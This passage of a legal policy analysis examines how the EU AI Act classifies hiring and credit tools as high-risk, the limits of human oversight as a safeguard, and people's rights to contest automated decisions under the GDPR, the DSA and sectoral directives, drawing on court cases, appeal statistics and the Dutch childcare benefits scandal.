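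Because the bar doesn't depend on how much harm the profiling could do, it can apply to trivial cases. The Commission exempts software that schedules interviews using the times candidates say they are free. If the software instead used their personal data to predict who would prefer a morning interview, it might be profiling, since the legal definition lists preferences among the personal aspects it covers. The worst likely result would be an inconvenient appointment. But with a clear bar, authorities don't have to argue with every provider about whether its way of judging people is serious enough.

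### Who checks the exemption?

The provider decides for itself whether a condition applies. Before selling the system, it must document the system's purpose, why the use is on the list, which condition the system meets and why the system does not profile anyone. National authorities can ask for this assessment at any time. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to get around the rules, it can order corrections and impose a penalty.

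Authorities can check an exempted system only if they know it exists, so the Act requires providers to register such systems in the EU database. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have abolished this duty. In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for keeping registration to preserve public accountability in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), as the National Law Review reports. The Parliament and the Council both restored the duty but simplified what providers have to enter, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing on the final deal.

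In the simplification, the European Parliament and Council deleted two of the nine items that providers had to enter for an exempted system. These were the list of member states where the system is available and a brief summary of why the provider considers it not to be high-risk. The entry must still name the condition that the provider relies on, but a journalist or a rejected applicant will not find the reasoning there. In the recital that explains the change, lawmakers describe registration as "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability. An authority can still demand the full assessment, so the change mainly deprives the public of useful information.

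The Commission can also add to or modify the four conditions if there is concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if such evidence shows that deletion is necessary to maintain the level of protection. Only the Parliament and the Council can change the bar on profiling.

### Oversight as a duty

In paragraphs 70 and 71 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission says that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system falls under a listed use, because only the intended purpose counts. A tool for ranking applicants has the same purpose whether or not a recruiter checks the ranking. Human involvement can matter for the exemption, but only as evidence that the software's task is narrow or preparatory, or that it merely improves work a person has already completed, so a provider can't exempt a system simply by requiring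 a human to take part.

The Commission adds that human oversight is one of the duties that come with the high-risk tier. Article 14 requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
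- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

The provider can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd, at least two competent people normally have to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Article 14 doesn't require a second person for any other high-risk use in Annex III.

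Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's commentary, summarises the position by calling oversight "not a design feature that avoids" the high-risk tier. Letting oversight lower the tier would be close to circular. If the hiring tool escaped the tier because a recruiter checks each ranking, Article 14 and the employer's duty to put competent people with real authority in charge would no longer apply. Nothing in the AI Act's high-risk rules would then guarantee the checking that had justified the lower tier.

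The Commission's view is also more practical because a provider has to know the tier before it sells the tool, when it can't yet know how each customer will use it. One employer's recruiter may read all 300 applications, while another's reads only ten. If the tier depended on the recruiter's diligence, the same product would need different paperwork for different customers, and its tier could change when a recruiter left.

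Providers can also easily add a human who makes no difference to the outcome. The draft guidelines describe software that checks applicants' backgrounds and rates them as low, medium or high risk. A caseworker formally reviews the files, but employers may push high-risk applicants down the list or exclude them before she opens a file. Experiments on human reviewers give further reason to doubt that a person's presence is much of a safeguard. If presence were enough for a lower tier, providers would have a strong incentive to add an "approve" button and do nothing more.

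### Different uses in the same tier

One objection is that this treats very different arrangements alike. One employer might read every application and consult the ranking only to settle a tie. Another might interview whoever ranks highest, and a third might let the software send rejections without involving anyone. Applicants would care a great deal which of these employers they had applied to, but all three use high-risk systems. For decisions about existing workers, such as promotion or dismissal, the European Commission explicitly groups automated decisions with those in which a manager "significantly relies" on the system.

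The German dependence matrix would count the careful employer's control in its favor. The AI Act does not lower the tier when the employer reads all 300 applications, or when the provider designs a tool that encourages recruiters to do so. A rule that ignores good practice when assigning tiers may lead some companies to do only what their tier requires.

The Act partly accounts for these differences within the tier. Article 14 requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a tool that rejects people automatically should need stronger measures than one that breaks ties. However, the Act doesn't specify how much stronger, and the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance, so two similar tools could have quite different safeguards.

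The objection is weak when the difference depends on the employer's habits, because a provider can't promise that customers will read 300 applications. It is stronger when the provider can build the human's role into the product. Suppose the tool hides its scores until the recruiter has read and scored every application herself. It then shows her the five applicants whose two scores differ most, and she decides whether to look again. The software can't screen anyone out before a person has read their application, and this doesn't depend on the recruiter's good intentions. Its scores may still change her mind, but they have much less influence than a ranking she sees first.

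This second-opinion tool would still be high-risk because scoring applicants is profiling. More generous final guidelines on human involvement would not change that. There is a reasonable case for lighter duties, but the Parliament and the Council would have to change the law, and they left that rule in place when they amended the Act in 2026. They would also need to decide what happens when an employer switches off the feature that hides the scores.

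### Filing, ranking and rejecting

For example, three versions of the applicant-ranking tool process the same 300 CVs. One files them, one ranks them, and one ranks them and rejects the applicants at the bottom.

The filing version extracts details such as qualifications and years of experience from each CV and puts them in a searchable database for recruiters. The European Commission's draft gives almost exactly this example and exempts it, because the function is limited and has no material impact on selection. The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but mistakenly cites the letter of the condition on preparatory tasks. Either condition is enough for the exemption. The provider still has to document its assessment and register the tool, but the employer has none of the high-risk duties, such as telling applicants about the software.

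But filing can cause harm. If the software misreads an applicant's 12 years of experience as two, and the recruiter searches for people with at least ten, she won't appear in the results and the recruiter will never open her CV. The software has influenced the outcome without making a judgement about her, and the effect on her is the same as if a ranking had put her last.

The Commission's examples nearly contradict each other on this point. It classifies as high-risk a tool that searches CV databases and websites using criteria recruiters enter, such as years of experience, and then draws up a shortlist. But a recruiter who types "at least ten years" into the exempt database also gets a list of names. The best explanation is probably that the high-risk tool infers which profiles match, whereas the database only retrieves what the recruiter asked for. That distinction is hard to apply when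 the search box accepts a request such as "experienced and good with customers".

The ranking version is clearly high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. In the Commission's example, the tool scores candidates and labels some of them the "top 5", while recruiters remain free to review or override the result. The tool also profiles applicants, which alone would rule out the exemption. The provider could not avoid the high-risk classification by selling the tool as filing software. Freshfields notes that a mismatch between what a system does and how the provider describes it offers no protection.

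The rejecting version sends a standard email to everyone ranked below the top 30. It belongs to the same tier as the ranking version, although it removes the chance that a recruiter will scroll down and notice the candidate in 41st place. Most of the German models would count this extra automation as a higher risk. Under the AI Act, it affects only how much oversight the provider and the employer have to arrange.

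Article 14 requires that the recruiter be able to override or reverse the software's output, but not that a person approve each rejection. The provider might therefore offer a screen that lists the 270 rejected applicants, with a button to restore each one. The employer would need somebody competent to supervise the process, but Article 14 gives the applicants no right to make that person restore them. To contest a rejection, an applicant has to use the rules on contesting decisions, mainly those in the GDPR.

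## Which decisions can people contest in European law?

EU law gives people several narrower rights rather than a general right to contest decisions that software made or influenced. Lawmakers wrote these rights at different times for different problems. A person's rights can depend on how much of the decision the software made, whether the decision concerns credit or platform work, or whether the AI Act lists the system. Of the rights below, only the AI Act's right to an explanation depends on the system's tier.

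### Decisions without a human

Article 22 of the GDPR has the widest reach. It concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Recital 71, which explains the article, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. If the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

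The person holds these rights against the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use her data. In the hiring example, the controller is normally the employer, because the company that sells the ranking tool only processes data on the employer's behalf.

The 270 applicants ranked below the top 30 have a good argument that Article 22 covers them, since nobody read their applications. The employer might argue that a recruiter chose to read 30 applications and not 50, but she made that choice without considering any of the 270 individually. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, token human involvement also doesn't take a decision outside Article 22. A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

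The employer then needs one of the three justifications. Consent is a weak one, because an applicant may fear that refusing it will lose her the job. Contractual necessity is more promising. According to the 2018 guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to sift them automatically. An employer with 300 applications will find it harder to argue that automation is necessary, since a recruiter could read them all in a few days.

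If none of the justifications applies, the automated rejections are illegal. The article gives people the right to contest an automated decision only if the GDPR permits that decision. Someone who receives a prohibited decision can instead complain to a data protection authority or go to court, where they can also claim compensation.

Article 22 doesn't set a standard for reviewing a contested decision or require the organisation to change one that turns out to be wrong. The GDPR's general deadline for answering requests is one month, and the organisation can add two more if the request is complex. An employer can therefore meet the deadline but reply too late to interview an applicant who contested a rejection.

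### When a credit score is a decision

The German company SCHUFA sells scores that estimate how likely people are to make their payments. It groups people with similar characteristics and assumes that each person will behave as others in the group have. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her.

OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to say which factors it had used and how much weight each had. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

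In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which noticed a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had made no decision. The lender could not explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) whether the score was itself an automated decision.

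The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, answered that it can be. The judges split Article 22 into three conditions and found that scoring met all of them:

- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include a calculated probability.
- **It must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and software calculated the score.
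- **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** According to the Wiesbaden court, a bank that received a low score refused the loan in almost all cases.

A score is therefore an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this conclusion rests on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score might not be a decision if a bank gave it little weight. That makes the right hard to rely on, because a rejected borrower seldom knows how often the bank lends despite a low score.

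The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A data protection authority can therefore act against unlawful scoring before any borrower complains. This especially helps people who never learn that a company scored them.

More than five years after her complaint, OQ still had no final answer. The CJEU sent the case back to Wiesbaden, where the judges had to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. They had serious doubts, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU ruled that any such law must give people the right to obtain human intervention, express their views and challenge the decision.

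A borrower who gets SCHUFA to correct a score may still not get the loan, because SCHUFA can't grant it. The bank can, but it may be unable to judge the score, so the borrower may have to contest the same refusal with both.

How the judgment applies to an employer that runs its own ranking tool is less certain. The CJEU worded its answer for a credit agency that passes a score to somebody else, and the gap it wanted to close hardly exists when a single employer can both explain the ranking and reconsider the rejection. But the court looked at what happened in practice rather than at who formally had the last word. A recruiter who always invites the six highest-ranked applicants would struggle to show that she made the decision, as would the Polish counsellors, who hardly ever changed a profile.

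Article 22 still requires the software to have much more influence on a decision than the AI Act does. A system listed in the Act stays in the high-risk tier unless it has almost no effect on the substance of decisions. Under the SCHUFA judgment, Article 22 applies only if the score plays a "determining role". Many tools that advise officials, recruiters and bank staff fall between these two thresholds, so they are high-risk but don't trigger Article 22.

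### What does a company have to explain?

In the second major case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman whom the court calls CK. It did so because an automated check by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company appealed, arguing that it didn't have to tell her anything more because the rest was a trade secret. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company because telling CK that it gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her did not explain how it had arrived at her score.

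This ruling was final, but CK still got nothing. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK went to court again. The administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought that the company should disclose:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
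- the value it had assigned to CK for each factor
- the ranges within which it treated different data as equivalent.

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, all calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the company's answer. She had good reason to check it, because the information the company had sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the actual profiling had led to her being turned down for a €10 contract.

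In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person affected can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. A company also cannot refuse to give an explanation because its system is too complicated.

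For profiling like this, the CJEU suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. Huang and Grote discuss this kind of counterfactual explanation.

A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The same applies to data about other people, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

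The judges justified the right to an explanation on the grounds that people can't properly express their point of view or contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Together, the two judgments mean that a company whose score counts as a decision also has to explain the score.

An understandable explanation may still be wrong, as CK found. The CJEU partly dealt with this problem. If the result the company reported to her differed from the one it gave the phone operator, the company has to explain the difference, and she can obtain her actual credit profile through the ordinary right of access to her data. But the court didn't say that she must be able to check the explanation herself.

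These rights help with two of the three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues think should persuade a decision-maker. An applicant who sees her file can find a wrong entry, and if she knows which data the tool used, she may notice that it left out a decisive fact. But she has no right to learn what other, equally good models would have predicted about her.

### The applicant whom the recruiter did read

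Two applicants might be rejected after the tool ranks them. It ranks one 200th, and nobody opens her application. It ranks the other 25th, and the recruiter reads her CV carefully, takes the ranking into account and prefers six other people.

The applicant in 200th place can argue that Article 22 covers her rejection, and so can ask for an explanation and a human review, but the applicant in 25th place can't because a person made the decision about her. The GDPR guarantees the explanation that CK won only for solely automated decisions. An employer that improves its human oversight may therefore reduce its applicants' rights to contest decisions.

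That is defensible if the recruiter's attention makes mistakes less likely. But a wrong score may have influenced her, and the applicant cannot make anyone consider that possibility. The Data Ethics Commission proposed a right to information for everyone subject to profiling, which would have covered the applicant.

Both applicants have the right to see their personal data and have errors corrected, no matter how the employer made its decision. If the software misread an applicant's experience, the applicant can have the figure corrected, but the correction doesn't oblige the employer to reopen the selection.

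Both can also sue the employer for discrimination under equality law. They need facts from which a court can presume discrimination, and a rejection letter rarely contains any. In *Meister* (2012), the CJEU held that EU law did not entitle a rejected applicant to learn whether the employer had hired somebody else, although refusing to disclose any information could count against the employer.

### A complaint and an explanation under the AI Act

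Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act. They don't have to be affected themselves, so a digital rights group could report a hiring tool that no applicant has heard of. Complaints can concern any part of the Act, including the bans and the transparency duties.

The market surveillance authority must take the complaint into account, but Article 85 doesn't entitle the complainant to an outcome. If the authority finds that the hiring tool breaks the rules, it can order the provider to fix or withdraw it. That may protect later applicants, but it doesn't get the complainant an interview. Complainants have a stronger position under the GDPR because a national court can fully review a data protection authority's decision on their complaint, as the CJEU confirmed in the SCHUFA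 judgment. OQ used this right to go to court after the commissioner rejected her complaint.

Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation from the deployer. It applies if:

- the deployer took a decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output
- the system's use is on the Annex III list, in any area except critical infrastructure
- the decision has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way
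- she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies even if the software did not make the decision alone, so the applicant in 25th place is entitled to an explanation. The employer might tell her that the tool put her among the 30 people whose applications the recruiter read, and that the recruiter then preferred candidates with management experience. If she has managed a team for five years, she would know that there had been a mistake.

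But Article 86 would not entitle her to a review by the employer, a correction or compensation, and it sets no deadline. She would have to use the explanation to bring a claim under another law, such as equality law.

The right in Article 86 doesn't cover the regulated products in Annex I, so a patient can't use it to ask about software that missed her tumour. It also doesn't cover listed systems that are exempt from the high-risk tier, such as the tool that only files CVs, even if the tool misreads one. It doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so people who receive a solely automated decision will mostly rely on the GDPR.

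Articles 85 and 86 of the AI Act are in a chapter on enforcement that began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules but not this chapter. People can already complain under Article 85 about a banned practice, if their country has an authority ready to receive the complaint. But Article 86 depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the classification rules for Annex III don't apply until 2 December 2027, so an applicant probably can't use Article 86 before then.

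She may not be able to use the right to an explanation afterwards either. Read literally, the Act's exemption for systems already on the market also frees the employer from explaining decisions based on those systems.

### Couriers, borrowers and people who post online

Three newer laws go further than Article 22 in particular sectors. All three cover decisions in which software only assisted, and two set out when the company must change its decision.

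The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. For other decisions that an automated system makes or supports, the worker can ask the platform for an explanation and talk to a contact person with the authority to discuss the decision. The platform must give written reasons for the more serious decisions, including a refusal to pay for work.

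If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing with proper reasons. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay adequate compensation. It must also prevent similar infringements, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it. Few of the other rights allow one person's complaint to lead to a software fix. These rules protect people whether or not they are employees, except for some self-employed people covered by a separate regulation on business users.

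Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so these rights are only now due to take effect. A directive does not normally bind a private company by itself, so if a government has missed the deadline, a courier whose app suspends her can rely on the GDPR against the platform but generally not on the directive.

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 has applied since 20 November 2026. Governments had to adopt national laws a year earlier. France, for example, did so by ordinance in September 2025. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" offers, but not mortgages.

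When a lender's assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, she has the right to ask the lender for a clear explanation, give her own point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan. If the lender refuses her the loan, it must tell her about the automated processing and how to contest the result.

This would have helped OQ, who was caught between SCHUFA and the lender. A borrower in her position can now ask the lender to reconsider without showing that the lender nearly always follows the score. The lender must review the refusal but may confirm it. CK would probably gain nothing, since an ordinary phone contract is not a consumer loan.

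The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since 17 February 2024, lets people contest some decisions by online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. If a platform removes a post, makes it less visible, or suspends an account, it must give the user reasons. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge through the platform's internal system.

The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and it may not settle complaints by automated means alone. A user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to a certified body outside the platform, free or for a small fee. That body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision doesn't bind the platform. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform decides to leave it up. Micro and small companies are exempt from most of these rules.

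Under the Digital Services Act, users can contest a platform's decision whether software or a moderator made it, and regardless of how badly it affected them. Somebody whose holiday photo is removed has a better procedure for contesting the removal than a job applicant has for contesting a rejection that may keep her out of work. This is partly because platforms make so many of these decisions that each one has to be easy to challenge, and partly because restoring a photo is much easier than reversing a hiring decision.

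### The proposal to change Article 22

The European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 on 19 November 2025, as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. This package and the separate one that amended the AI Act are both called the "Digital Omnibus". The proposal has not become law, so the original Article 22 still applies.

The Commission proposes to replace the current article's opening, which gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, with a statement of when an organisation may make one. EDRi objects that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, also fears that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier.

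Automated decisions would still be lawful only in the same three situations, so the new opening matters less than these critics suggest. A clause about contracts would have more effect. Under the Commission's wording, an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. For the employer with 300 applications, it would no longer matter whether a recruiter had time to read them. The 270 applicants could still ask for human intervention and contest their rejections, but they would lose their best argument that the employer should not have automated them.

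The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, have resisted at least part of this. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text seemed to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from 22 June, also appears to restore the right not to be subject to an automated decision, and it repeats the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The presidency's list of GDPR simplifications in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from 11 June, includes none for Article 22. It is less clear whether the governments would accept the Commission's clause about contracts.

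Another part of the package could affect people who contest decisions just as much. The Commission wants to let organisations refuse a request for access to personal data, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting her data. An employer might try to use this against a rejected applicant who wants her file as evidence of discrimination. The June draft seems to require proof of abusive intention instead, which would protect the applicant better, because wanting evidence for an honest claim is hardly abusive.

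The governments failed to agree on 7 October 2026 but settled their position two weeks later, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the Parliament expects to settle its own position in February. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). The two institutions can't start negotiating until the Parliament has voted, so Article 22 will not change before 2027.

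### Triggers and tiers

The table compares seven decisions by tier and by what the person affected can do about them. It assumes that the software counts as an AI system and shows the tiers that will apply once the high-risk rules start. The decision on the application that the recruiter read is high-risk but hard to contest. The user whose post disappears can contest that decision, although it is not high-risk. Lawmakers listed hiring tools as high-risk because of the harm they can do, but they wrote the complaint rules for online platforms because of the power platforms have over what people can say.

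| Decision | AI Act tier | What triggers a right | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer rejects an applicant whose application nobody read | High-risk | GDPR: solely automated, with a significant effect | An explanation and a human review, or a finding that the automation was illegal |
| **High-risk but hard to contest:** a recruiter reads an application, considers the ranking and rejects the applicant | High-risk | AI Act: a decision based on a listed system, probably from December 2027 | An explanation, but no review |
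| A bank refuses a loan after a low credit score | High-risk | Consumer Credit Directive: automated processing in the assessment. GDPR: strong reliance on the score | A review by the bank and an explanation of the score |
| A phone company refuses a contract after an automated credit check | High-risk | GDPR: solely automated, with a significant effect | An explanation and a human review |
| A delivery app suspends a courier | High-risk | Platform Work Directive: a decision that software took or supported, once national law is in place | Written reasons, a reply within two weeks, and correction or compensation if the app infringed the courier's rights |
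| A letting agency's software rejects a tenant automatically | Possibly not high-risk | GDPR: solely automated, with a significant effect | An explanation and a human review, or a finding that the automation was illegal |
| **Contestable but not high-risk:** a social network removes a post | Normally not high-risk | Digital Services Act: the removal itself, whoever or whatever decided on it | Reasons, a free complaint, reversal if the complaint is justified, and a non-binding outside decision |

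## Do people contest decisions, and does it help?

A right to contest protects people only if they use it, win when they are right and get back most of what they lost. A risk model that rates a system as less risky because it offers redress depends on much of this happening. Evidence is scarce for decisions about hiring, credit and benefits, because few employers, banks or agencies publish how many people object and how many succeed. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish such figures, so the best data are about removed posts and suspended accounts.

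### Appeals to the platform

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users in the EU appealed against 165 million moderation decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' standardised reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed, or 39.1%. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes.

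Platforms reverse contested decisions at very different rates. The online shop SHEIN reversed its decision in 93.5% of about 515,000 complaints, TikTok in 46.2% of 15.4 million and YouTube in 9.6% of 7 million. Apple reversed only 8 of 370 account decisions that people appealed (Rijo, 2026, *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*). A high rate could mean that the original decisions were bad, that the platform reviews complaints carefully, or that it loses little by restoring a product listing. A low rate is consistent with either good first decisions or careless reviews.

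Reversal figures are more useful as a minimum count of errors. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) treats a reversal as an error that the platform has conceded, with an allowance for complaints it upheld but should have refused. By that measure, TikTok conceded about 7.1 million errors. It also reported 258.7 million actions taken on its own initiative against content or accounts that broke its terms, according to data collected by Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. So roughly 2.8% of its decisions were wrong by its own admission, and nobody knows how many of the uncontested ones were also wrong.

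Dividing TikTok's 15.4 million complaints by the same 258.7 million actions suggests that users contest about 6% of decisions. The estimate is rough because some complaints concern older decisions or posts that TikTok chose to leave up. The number of actions is also uncertain. The EU's public database should match TikTok's report, but Trujillo and colleagues found only 169.2 million of these actions there, which would raise the share to 9%. For YouTube, the database held about 170,000 such actions on users' content, while the company's report gave nearly 30 million. Platforms and officials were still discussing such inconsistencies at a meeting on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

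The figure for hiring may be even lower than 6%. When a platform removes a video, the person who posted it can see that it is gone, receives reasons and can complain in the same app. A rejected job applicant may not know that software ranked her, and she may worry about annoying an employer she hopes to apply to again.

Platforms can also make complaints less effective. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, does not let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). Meta denies breaking the rules. In the second half of 2025, YouTube suspended users about 1.5 million times for manifestly unfounded complaints, by Maynard's count. Some of these users were presumably filing complaints in bulk, but the threat of suspension could also discourage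 users with valid complaints.

### Appeals outside the platform

Very few people take the next step and go to an out-of-court body. The largest platforms reported 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints they had decided themselves. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube among others, and describes its work in its *Transparency Report* (2026). Its latest figures are in *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), published in November. It received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026, compared with about 24,000 in the year to March.

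| Who reviewed the decision | Period | Rate is a share of | Went against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | First two years of the rules | 165 million appealed decisions | 30% |
| Largest platforms | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome | 39.1% |
| Out-of-court bodies | January to June 2025 | Closed cases among more than 1,800 disputes | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 decisions after seeing the content | 59% |
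| Appeals Centre Europe | October 2025 to September 2026 | Cases in which it could review the content | 74% |

People who go this far probably have stronger cases than most, so these rates don't mean that platforms are wrong half the time. The 59% also combines two kinds of dispute. In most, someone wanted the platform to remove another person's post. In the rest, users wanted their own content restored, and the centre sided with them in 52% of nearly 600 cases.

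The centre often can't review a decision. If a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may make a "default decision" in the user's favour without examining the case. In the year to March 2026, 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions were default decisions. Including them would raise the success rate from 59% to 88%, and such decisions probably also explain much of the 85.5% rate that Maynard calculates for all out-of-court bodies. People who had lost their accounts fared worst. They brought more than 5,000 eligible disputes, and the centre had enough material to review fewer than 150 of them.

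A user who wins may still get nothing, because the decisions don't bind platforms. The centre doesn't know how often platforms carry them out, but some do. For example, a Czech photographer contested the removal of an artistic nude in December 2025, and the picture was back on Facebook in March 2026.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal could object to a decision and then go to court, but for years this helped very few of them.

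The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and could demand it back later. From 2013 it used a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined the riskiest ones by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials weren't told why an application had scored highly. Parents usually didn't know they had been scored. They could dispute the demand for money, but they couldn't show that the suspicion behind it came from something irrelevant, such as not having Dutch nationality.

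The parents also had to prove their innocence. The authority asked for evidence of what they had paid for childcare, often without telling them what was missing. If a parent couldn't account for a small part of her own contribution, the authority could reclaim the whole benefit, sometimes several years' worth, and demand tens of thousands of euros. Officials believed the law required this, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, agreed until October 2019. Before then, a parent could lose her case even if she convinced the judges that her mistake was trivial.

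In Dutch administrative law an objection doesn't normally suspend the decision, so the authority could collect the debt while the parent waited for an answer. It could also refuse an ordinary repayment plan to parents whom it accused of intent or gross negligence. By the time a family won, it might already have lost its home or broken up under the strain, which a refund could not undo.

A parliamentary inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the administrative courts in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The risk model was only one cause. Many parents came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childminding agency, and the all-or-nothing rule would have been cruel without any software. But an assessor checking in 2015 whether parents could appeal would have found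 that they could, and a matrix that counts redress might have placed the system in a lower tier.

Something similar happened in Michigan, which in 2013 began using software called MiDAS to check unemployment claims for fraud. An estimated 85% of its fraud findings were false, according to Malik, Viljanen and colleagues (2022) in *Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context*. People appealed less often than researchers expected because the procedure was confusing. Even so, there were too many cases for the available hearings, so people waited longer while the state took money from their wages and tax refunds. An appeals office that can handle occasional human mistakes may be overwhelmed when software repeats one mistake thousands of times.

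### Do human reviewers correct algorithms?

A successful appeal usually needs a person willing to disagree with the software. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes the largest European experiment on whether people will do so. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking.

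The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game that measured how much money they would return to a lender. They then trained models to predict these results from people's personal details. The "fair" models could not use gender or nationality. The "generic" models could, and they favoured men and Germans.

Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. About a third of the professionals worked alone, a third saw grades from a fair model, and a third saw grades from a generic model. The last group also received a warning that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

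The professionals followed advice from the fair and generic models equally often. They had favoured women when working alone. This preference disappeared with the fair model, while with the generic model they favoured men instead. The generic model also increased discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not remove the nationality bias.

Participants ignored much of the advice, but the prejudice in it still influenced their choices. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

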